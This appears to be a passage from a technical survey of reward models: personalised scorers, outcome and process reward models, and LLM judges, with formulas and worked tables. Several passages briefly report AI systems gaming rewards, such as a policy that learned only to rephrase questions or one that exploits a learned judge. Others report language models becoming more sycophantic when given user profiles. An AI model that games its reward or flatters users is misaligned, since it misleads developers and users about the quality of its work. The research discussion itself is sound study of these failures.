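| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the mean-and-variance form, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical form gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both forms, the lower r² on the mixture made it detectable without any information about which objective applied to which pair.

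The evidence for risk aversion is weaker. The improvement from 25.1% to 20.3% is a difference of only nine prompts, though the categorical version's improvement is larger. The team also did not train a policy on these scores. Risk aversion also penalises every response that divides raters, including those very valuable to a minority. In the college example, a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation has a 1st percentile of −7.3 for the grant information and −0.1 for other content, so a risk-averse scorer would also rank the grant last.

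### Unreliable and strategic raters

Pooling gives the same weight to careful and careless judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that less consistent raters judged content less harmful, so their errors did not cancel out. The study repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

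Raters may also have a reason to lie. Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Across all pairwise comparisons, A has 8 wins, B has 7 and C has none. If the two raters who prefer B claim to prefer C to A, then A drops to 6 wins and B comes first with 7.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, a single rater who exaggerates a preference about something nobody cares about can reduce the average benefit to almost nothing, even under a method designed for diverse raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, but with k raters, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. As a compromise, they propose estimating each rater's reward function separately and taking the median of each parameter, which limits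 the effect of exaggeration. Under restrictive assumptions about the available policies, raters then have little to gain from lying, and the resulting policy approaches the optimal one as the number of raters and the amount of data increase.

The incentive to lie also depends on how developers use the scores. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between two options at random, with probabilities learned from pooled labels. On average, this benefits each person as much as picking a random rater for every question and following that rater's choice. If raters always know which option they prefer, lying can only hurt them. In the example above, lying would make the two B supporters see C more often when the choice was between A and C. Their lie helps them only when the developer keeps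 the top-scoring response, as in best-of-n.

These results describe what raters could gain, but hired labelers who never use the finished model may have little reason to seek that gain. Pooling can also leave people worse off when raters are honest. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Pooled training left some of them worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Setting a minimum benefit for each person solved this but lowered the average benefit.

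### Scoring for a particular user

Much of the later work tries to give the scorer the missing context. A personalised reward model takes a description of the user, u, as a third input and computes r(x, u, y). If u included family income, the model could rank the grant information first for low-income students and last for everyone else, without either group outvoting the other.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) distinguishes three designs. The developer can add information about the user to the input, give each user a small set of personal parameters, or train a shared starting point that adapts to a new user from a few examples. All three must work with very little data per user. *PerSPL* (2026) tries to supplement this data by generating labels for responses the user never compared.

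Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested how much general scorers miss of what individual users want. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Human raters gave both kinds of response high marks for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, averaging at least 4.89 out of 5 for the first kind and at least 4.30 for the second. For meeting the user's wishes, the averages were about 4.9 and 1.5.

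The best scorer, also Gemini 3 Flash, ranked responses with 72% to 76% accuracy, depending on the subject. With the user's list in its prompt, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The increase is strong evidence that the missing information matters, but the lower accuracy does not show that the model is bad at personalisation, because it had no information about the user. The higher accuracy is also overstated, since the same model had used the lists to write the responses. Even simple classifiers that saw only style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, were right 61% to 65% of the time.

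A real system would have to infer the user's wishes. When Ma and colleagues gave existing scorers the user's past questions, their accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a second model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes. For scorers trained to use the history, adding it helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

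The team also checked whether benchmark accuracy predicts how useful a scorer is for best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning. The rank correlations were 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, higher than for earlier personalised benchmarks, but with only six scorers they could easily be due to chance. The least accurate scorer came second on both tasks.

Results from real users are less encouraging. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's reward function into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. On Community Alignment, fitting the shared part raised accuracy from 64% to 67%, while the personal part lowered it by 0.07 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The personal part didn't help even people with more than 250 labelled pairs, and it lowered accuracy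 by 1.2 points for new users with five pairs each. They also found no benefit on PRISM, a dataset with raters from 75 countries.

The method works when personal differences are strong. On artificial users with conflicting preferences, personal reward functions reached 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for a single shared one. But the team used fixed text representations from a general reward model, which may have lost some of what distinguishes one person's taste from another's.

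Positive results elsewhere often come from tests on artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on three widely used benchmarks whose users differ by design, because researchers built the users' preferences from different dimensions of quality or from combinations of existing reward models. Eldagla and colleagues also report that a software bug affected the published accuracies of LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. On corrected data, LoRe did about 3 points worse than the general reward model it started from.

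Judging personalisation is difficult even for people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained raters agreed only moderately on how well a response suited a user, and learned reward models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings.

A more fundamental objection is that people may prefer responses that flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on messages in which artificial users made doubtful claims. Placing a matching user profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found more agreement when models had a profile of the user, except in GPT-5.1. These experiments tested models that write responses, so they are only indirect evidence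 about scorers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for flattery in the preference data. The preferred response was only slightly more agreeable on average, often in cases where the user was right. But the results depended heavily on who was judging and why. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A personalised scorer trained on votes like Chatbot Arena's could learn to reward agreement with each user's mistakes.

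This risk depends on what information the scorer has about the user. Family income helps identify which students need to hear about a grant, but a student's opinion of their own application essay mainly helps predict which feedback they would like to hear.

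## Scoring by correct answers and by reasoning steps

A program can label answers to many mathematics problems as correct or incorrect by checking them against known solutions. These labels don't depend on who is judging, and a developer can produce millions of them without paying raters. But when a user asks a new question, there is no known solution to check against, so developers train models to predict whether the check would mark an answer correct.

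### Predicting whether the answer is right

An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution ends in the correct answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), although Lambert notes that the name came a year later. They also released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. A solution got the label 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and a second model learned to predict these labels.

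If c is the label and p is the predicted probability, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

A prediction of 0.8 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.22 if the answer is correct and 1.61 if it is wrong. Over many similar solutions, the average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share that are correct. Cobbe and colleagues instead used squared error, which is lowest at the same prediction, and reported that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

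Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, p has a fixed zero point. A prediction of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a correct answer on any problem, so developers can apply one cut-off to all problems. However, the prediction is reliable only for solutions like those in the training data.

The model can predict the label either once at the end of the solution or after every token. In the second version, every token in a solution has the same label, and the loss is averaged over tokens. A prediction made halfway through then estimates how often solutions that begin this way end correctly, much like a state value. Cobbe and colleagues found that the token-level version learned more slowly but eventually chose better solutions, while the solution-level version soon overfitted. They suggest that predicting at every token encourages the model to evaluate the reasoning instead of memorising answers. Dropout, which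 randomly switches off parts of the network during training, removed most of the difference between the two versions.

With best-of-n over 100 solutions per problem, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The method didn't help when there were few training problems. Accuracy rose as more solutions were sampled, up to about 400 per problem, then fell, probably because a larger search finds more wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. Using a large model to write solutions and a small one to score them worked much better than the reverse, which suggests that the scorers often relied on rough cues and did not check the work thoroughly.

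### Labelling each step

A correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice each time. The model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number to get 12. The answer is correct, so an outcome label marks the whole solution as good.

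A process reward model instead scores each step, which usually means each line of the solution. With a label cᵢ and a prediction pᵢ for step i, the loss adds up over the steps:

loss = −Σᵢ [cᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The labels originally came from people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral included valid steps that were misleading or unhelpful. They stopped at the first mistake, which kept costs down and made the comparison with outcome labels fairer. Outcome labels also show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but not where it is.

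The labelers for Uesato and colleagues also looked for the first major mistake, but every step from that point on counted as incorrect. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built from difficult open-ended problems, likewise counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error. Under this rule, a step's score is the probability that the step and everything before it are correct.

To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. Three common rules can disagree:

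| Rule | Eight steps, each scored 0.95 | Three steps, scored 0.98, 0.80 and 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The product of the step scores is the probability that every step is correct, provided that each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. It tends to favour short solutions. The minimum depends only on the weakest step. The last score is enough if it covers all the steps so far, but if it covers only the final step, earlier mistakes don't affect the result. In practice the choice may not matter much. When Lightman and colleagues selected from 1,860 solutions to each problem, the product chose a correct answer for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%.

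### Outcome labels against step labels

The first two large comparisons appear to conflict. In both, a scorer chose one of about 100 solutions to each problem, and the table shows how often the chosen answer was correct. A majority vote takes the most common answer and needs no scorer.

| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | GSM8K | Recent science and mathematics exams |
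| Human step labels | 9,856 | About 800,000 |
| Majority vote | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 85.2% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 85.9% | 72.9% |

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, also had people check the reasoning in solutions with correct answers. At least one step was wrong in 11.4% of the solutions chosen by majority vote, 4.4% of those chosen by the outcome model and 3.5% of those chosen by the process model. The last two figures are too uncertain to show which model is better. Both models improved the reasoning as well as the answers, even though the outcome model was trained without step labels.

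The outcome model had apparently learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels used to train it just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to the right answer. The process model also started as a copy of the outcome model, which made the two more likely to give similar results.

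Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. They released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. They mostly labeled solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from the current process model, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. From a smaller experiment, they estimated that one label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

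Their two large scorers were trained on different solutions, so the exam results don't isolate the effect of the labels. To isolate it, the team trained small scorers on identical solutions, using its large process model in place of human labelers. Scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data tested. Outcome labels worked better when the large model supplied them than when they came from checking the final answer, because the large model could reject a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

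The same experiment may explain the disagreement. A small number of solutions with step labels gave about the same accuracy as a large number with outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison that Uesato and colleagues made. Step labels did better when there were as many of them as outcome labels. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but step labels cost far more per solution when people write them.

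### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels reasoning steps without human labelers. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and checks the final answers. The step's label is the share of those answers that are correct.

Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 eggs and two boxes of 6, and a quarter of the eggs are broken. How many are whole? The correct answer is 36. One solution begins with the three steps below, and the program samples eight rollouts after each step.

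| Step | Correct rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 eggs in the large boxes | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 2 × 6 = 12 in the small boxes, so 48 in total | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A quarter of 48 is 14, so 14 are broken | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds, so even the third step counts as correct, although it gets a quarter of 48 wrong (the answer is 12), because the model corrected the mistake in one of the eight rollouts. The drop from six successes to one is still a strong sign that something went wrong, while the rise from five to six could easily be chance.

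These labels estimate how likely a particular policy is to finish correctly, not whether the step is correct. A stronger policy might recover from the third step in seven of eight rollouts, which would raise the label to 0.875 even though the step is the same. On hard problems, a correct step can be labeled as wrong. If a policy succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66, making the hard label 0.

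More rollouts make the soft label more precise, but they can make the hard label worse. If the chance of recovering from a mistake is one in eight, at least one rollout succeeds 41% of the time with four rollouts, 66% with eight and 88% with sixteen. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. The labels' accuracy reached 86% with four rollouts and declined with more. Scorers trained on hard and soft labels still performed about equally well.

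They labelled around 440,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step and used the minimum rule to choose among 256 solutions to each problem. With solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, 44.5% of the chosen answers on the harder MATH dataset were correct, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for a majority vote. With solutions from DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, the method beat both by less than two percentage points.

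The step scores also worked as rewards in reinforcement learning. Rewarding each step raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while rewards from an outcome model raised it to 81.8%. However, when the same step scorer chose among the improved model's solutions to MATH problems, it did slightly worse than a majority vote. Wang, Li and colleagues think the scorer was no longer strong enough to judge the improved model.

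### Finding mistakes and choosing answers

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a process model can find mistakes, which counting correct answers among selected solutions does not. A scorer must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, so a scorer that accepts everything gets zero. The problems range from GSM8K to Olympiad level. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) says the original results showed that process models generalised poorly to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

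Rollout labels seem to be part of the reason. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step. They also trained a scorer on about 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K. The last column shows accuracy when each scorer chose among eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems.

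| Step labels | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the last two columns. Human labels were best for finding mistakes, but rollout labels were slightly better for choosing answers. This makes sense if a rollout label measures the chance of success, since best-of-8 accuracy depends only on the final answer. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, though, and a majority vote beat all three scorers with 66.2%.

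The scorer trained on rollout labels did well on GSM8K, where a model that has made no mistakes usually reaches the answer. On Omni-MATH, it accepted only 54% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 86% for the scorer trained on human labels. Rollouts that fail after correct steps would produce this pattern. However, a scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on the data released by Wang, Li and colleagues accepted 95% of correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the mistakes. So rollout labels can make a scorer too strict or too lenient, depending on the problems and the policy.

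Zhang and colleagues also found that existing process models often gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer appears. These models had partly turned into outcome models. A developer who measures only best-of-n could mistake this shift for progress in checking reasoning, especially because best-of-n rewards a lenient scorer for choosing solutions that reach correct answers through flawed steps.

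To fix this, they kept a solution only if the rollouts and the language model agreed on where the first mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on this data found mistakes much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels. After filtering, hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones, perhaps because a soft label still gives a correct step a low score when the rest of the problem is difficult.

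### Rewarding progress

If the aim is to get more correct answers, a scorer may not need to judge correctness. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a useful solution may contain repetitive or even incorrect steps that help a policy explore. They propose scoring each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of success. In the egg example, the second step scores 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125 and the third scores 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625.

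The difference matters in beam search, which keeps several unfinished solutions, samples possible next steps for each, and keeps the best results. In an example from the paper, ranking by the chance of success keeps a step that lowers that chance by 0.05 from a promising starting point and discards one that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker starting point. Adding the advantage to the score can keep the second step.

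Setlur and colleagues measure progress with rollouts from a separate policy, called the prover. Reinforcement learning on final answers already adjusts each step according to its advantage under the policy being trained, so adding the same advantage again contributes no new information. If π is the policy being trained and μ is the prover, the combined score is

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

where α sets the weight on progress.

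The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak one fails after every step, and a very strong one succeeds after every step, so in both cases the advantages are close to zero. One way to build a prover is to sample K solutions from the policy and count a success if any is correct. If one solution succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose q is 0.3 after a good step and 0.1 after a bad one:

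| K | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In the search experiments, K = 4 worked best. A prover can be weaker than the policy it helps. The best prover for a 27-billion-parameter model had only 9 billion parameters, presumably because it distinguished better between the larger model's steps.

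Beam search with these scores was more than 8 percentage points more accurate than best-of-n with an outcome model on MATH problems. In reinforcement learning, the scores improved accuracy by more than 7 points over an outcome model and matched its accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. Earlier process models with automatic labels had improved on outcome models by only 1 or 2 points. When the team rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of success instead of its progress, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem as easily from a rephrased question as from the original, so each rephrasing earned a high reward.

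### Step scoring beside answer checkers

In 2026, training on checkable answers often needs no outcome model, because a program can compute the reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using a process model reintroduces a weakness that such programs removed, because a policy can learn to exploit a learned judge. The paper instead proposes checking intermediate steps with programs where the task allows it. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using process scores as the main reward, because policies can raise them without reasoning better.

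But a program that checks only the final answer can't detect bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained one policy directly on whether its answers were correct and another on an outcome model's scores. Among solutions with correct answers, 12.4% of those from the first policy contained a wrong step, compared with 5.5% of those from the second. The raters disagreed about many of these cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap probably arose because the outcome model had learned to judge steps, while the answer check gave full reward to any solution with the right answer.

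Step scoring is also useful when there is no final answer to compare, as in a proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a scorer that reads proofs in ordinary language. These labels depend on whether a step follows logically rather than on whether some policy can finish the proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has a language model mark each step as verified, open or flawed. A step stays open by default, and the model can mark it as flawed only if it identifies a specific error. The model also can't verify a step by substituting a different argument, which would be like a rollout that recovers from a mistake.

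Outside mathematics, *BioPRM* (2026) scores the steps of biological laboratory protocols. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers models that search for documents while answering a question, where each step must be logically sound and supported by the retrieved text. Scoring is harder when a model takes actions, such as clicking through a website to buy something. Often no single action is clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate each action's quality from the eventual outcome. The score again depends on the policy that takes the remaining actions.

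## Language models that write a judgement before scoring

A language model can write an assessment of a response in ordinary language, giving reasons that a single-number scorer does not. A program then reads a verdict or a score from the assessment. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes generative reward models, which developers train to write such assessments, from general language models that are only instructed to judge. Using a general model this way is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge".

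### Reading a score from text

A pairwise judge reads a prompt and two responses and writes which response is better. A pointwise judge writes a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, for each response.

Another method computes the score from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling a token. The developer adds a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also gives the model a reference answer and uses the model's confidence as a reward in reinforcement learning.

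The same idea works for ratings. Suppose a judge rates three answers from 1 to 5 and gives the possible ratings these probabilities:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.10 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.50 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 5 | 2.85 |

Ranking the responses by their most likely rating puts C first and ties A with B. Ranking them by the probability-weighted mean breaks the tie and puts C last, because the mean includes the 60% chance that C deserves a 1 or a 2.

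This works less well when the judge reasons before it answers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, point out that the probabilities then often collapse towards 0 or 1. By the time the model reaches its verdict, the text it has just written has usually settled the question. The remaining uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model happened to write, so the developer samples K judgements, v₁ to v_K, and averages:

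score(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ P("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ)

If 70% of a judge's assessments of a response end in a confident "Yes" and the rest in a confident "No", a single assessment gives a score near 1 or 0. The average of 32 assessments has an expected value of about 0.7 and a standard error of about 0.08. This average estimates the judge's expected score across the reasoning it might write, not the expected score across raters or users. More samples reduce the randomness but don't correct a mistake that most of the assessments share.

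### Prompted judges

Lambert reproduces the judging prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models. The prompt instructs a language model to compare two responses on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and then print a code for A, B or a tie. It also instructs the model to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. Developers soon used such verdicts to create preference data as well as to test models.

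Lambert describes the common trick of setting the sampling temperature to 0, which makes such ratings steadier because the model always writes its most likely next token. The rating then stays the same from run to run, but the developer can no longer tell a clear case from one where slightly different reasoning would have reversed the verdict.

### Generative verifiers

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to judge solutions to mathematics problems. One version answered the yes/no question immediately, and another first wrote a step-by-step check. Both learned by ordinary next-token prediction, so the team could mix correct solutions into the training data:

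loss = loss on judgements + λ × loss on correct solutions

where λ sets the weight on the solutions. Learning to write solutions improved the judgements on every task, although too many solutions made them worse.

Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks for the training data. The team kept only checks that reached the right verdict, but this is a weak filter, because a random guess is right half the time. Gemini wrote better checks when it was given a reference solution, which the verifier was never given.

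In one test problem, Carol spends four hours writing a song, two hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the share of her working time spent editing. The proposed solution divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. A conventional outcome reward model gave this solution a 0.84 chance of being correct. The verifier's written check corrected the editing time to 1.5 hours, which makes the answer 20%, and the verifier's average score for the solution over 32 checks was 0.25.

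Using a 9-billion-parameter verifier to choose among solutions raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Most of the advantage came from the written check, since a version that gave its verdict without writing a check first was about as good as a conventional outcome model, or slightly better. The verifier also worked on problems harder than those it was trained on. On MATH, it matched an outcome model choosing from 32 solutions while choosing from only 5. On college mathematics its lead was small, at 56.1% against 53.0%. The trained verifiers also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted as a judge, although Gemini was the more capable model and had generated their training data.

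### Judges that write their own principles

Asking whether a response is correct works better for mathematics than for requests for advice or a poem, where the standard depends on the prompt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge from DeepSeek that first writes principles for the prompt, then criticises each response against them, and finally gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

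The principles have to be good to improve accuracy. On difficult chat pairs from RewardBench, Gemma-2-27B was right 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it had written itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct scores raised this to 68.0%. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles.

DeepSeek therefore trained the judge to write better ones, starting from Gemma-2-27B. In the first stage, models wrote several judgements for each prompt. The team discarded the wrong judgements, along with prompts that the model always got right, and fine-tuned the judge on the rest. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the judge received a reward of 1 when it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise, including when there was a tie for first place.

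At scoring time, the judge assesses the same responses many times, in a new random order each time, and a program adds up the scores. With 32 judgements, the total can be any whole number from 32 to 320, so ties become rarer. The team also trained a second scorer, a "meta reward model", to predict whether a judgement is correct, and kept only the half of the judgements it rated highest. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks.

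| Judgements sampled | All added up | Better half added up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The 4.9-point gain is relative to a single, randomly sampled judgement. One judgement written at temperature 0 reaches 69.9%, so in practice using 32 judgements and a second model adds 2.9 points. Most of those 2.9 points come from the filter, since adding up all 32 judgements gains only 1.1. Still, on RewardBench the sum of 32 judgements did about as well as a 671-billion-parameter judge.

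Sampling helps only if the sampled scores differ. A hybrid design that writes a critique and then passes it to a layer that outputs a single score gained only 0.3 points from eight samples, because the score hardly changed when the critique did.

### Training judges to reason

A judge's verdict on a labelled pair is either right or wrong, so a program can check it like the answer to a mathematics problem. Two projects in May 2025 used such checks to train judges by reinforcement learning.

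In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had the judge first classify the prompt. For a conversational prompt, the judge writes a list of criteria, weights each one and explains the choice before comparing the responses. For a reasoning problem, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its solution. The team first fine-tuned general models on about 8,700 judgements by stronger models, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. On the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors and resist the influence of style, the best version was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 73% for the best earlier model.

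In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge at Meta without human labels. For 17,000 real user prompts, a language model wrote the worse response of each pair by answering an altered version of the prompt. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with a wrong answer. The 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6% on PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences with checkable answers. A majority vote over 32 judgements raised its score to 70.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter version's from 59.8% to 61.3%.

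A pointwise version of the judge sees one response at a time and gives it a score from 0 to 10. It can be trained without ratings, because it scores both responses in a pair separately and is rewarded if the better one gets the higher score.

Later results conflict on whether reinforcement learning is necessary. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to compare short stories. Its accuracy was 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating the reasoning of a larger model, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, found imitation more effective than reinforcement learning for a judge that works in 72 languages. The difference may come from the models that the judges imitated. The multilingual judge learned only from examples that its teacher had judged correctly, mostly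 in subjects with definite answers, whereas a general model's reasoning may be a poor guide to which stories a particular set of voters liked.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A judge decides which criteria a response meets, and a program adds up the weights. To put the totals on a common scale, *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) uses

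score = (total − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

A rubric for the egg question might give 5 points for a time in minutes, 3 for separate soft and firm times, and 2 for saying whether to start in boiling water. It might also take off 2 for a false statement, so the totals would run from −2 to 10.

| Response | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Boil it for a while." | 0 | 0.17 |
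| "Boil it for eight minutes." | 5 | 0.58 |
| "Eight minutes for firm, six for soft." | 8 | 0.83 |

The developer can see why each response got its score and correct a criterion without retraining the judge. In the 2026 paper, the model writes rubrics for its own reasoning, and the resulting score supplements a reward of 1 or −1 for the final answer.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys where rubrics come from. People write some, and programs derive others by turning an instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions. Judges such as DeepSeek's and RM-R1 write their own, and other projects build libraries of reusable criteria. Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that a fluent assessment can still mislead if the rubric leaves out an important requirement. The egg rubric, for example, gives no credit for clear writing, so training against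 it does not encourage a policy to write clearly.

Only some criteria need a language model to score them. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for Chinese legal answers, developed with legal experts. Ordinary programs score style by comparing features such as sentence length and legal vocabulary with those of real court documents. A language model scores how well an answer handles the parties, facts, statutes and decision, each from 0 to 1, and a program averages the four scores.

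These scores often tied for responses of different quality. In reinforcement learning, when all the responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Cai and colleagues therefore turned the rubric scores into preference pairs and trained ordinary Bradley–Terry scorers on them. Answers that these scorers chose from several models' outputs averaged 66.3% on five legal tasks, compared with 60.3% for answers chosen by the rubric itself and 49.6% for an average model. A general-purpose scorer from Skywork reached 68.0%, so the legal rubrics gave no advantage in choosing answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the legal scorers improved policies on style, content and reasoning, and did better than rule-based rewards that scored only the outcome.

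### Order effects and a judge's own style

A pairwise judge may give a different verdict when the two responses swap places. Ordinary accuracy can hide this position bias, because a judge that always picks the first response is still right half the time if the order is random. A stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. This judge would then score 0%, and one that guesses at random would score 25%. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, Llama-3.3-70B's score by this measure rose from 48.6% to 60.0% after Whitehouse and colleagues trained it.

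Their training showed the judge both orders of every pair and included a reward for being right in both. Raychev and colleagues tried a similar bonus and later worked out that it had no effect. They gave a correct verdict a reward of 1, or 2 if the majority verdict was right in both orders. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of a group of judgements from each judgement's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight judgements are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, whether the reward for a correct verdict was 1 or 2.

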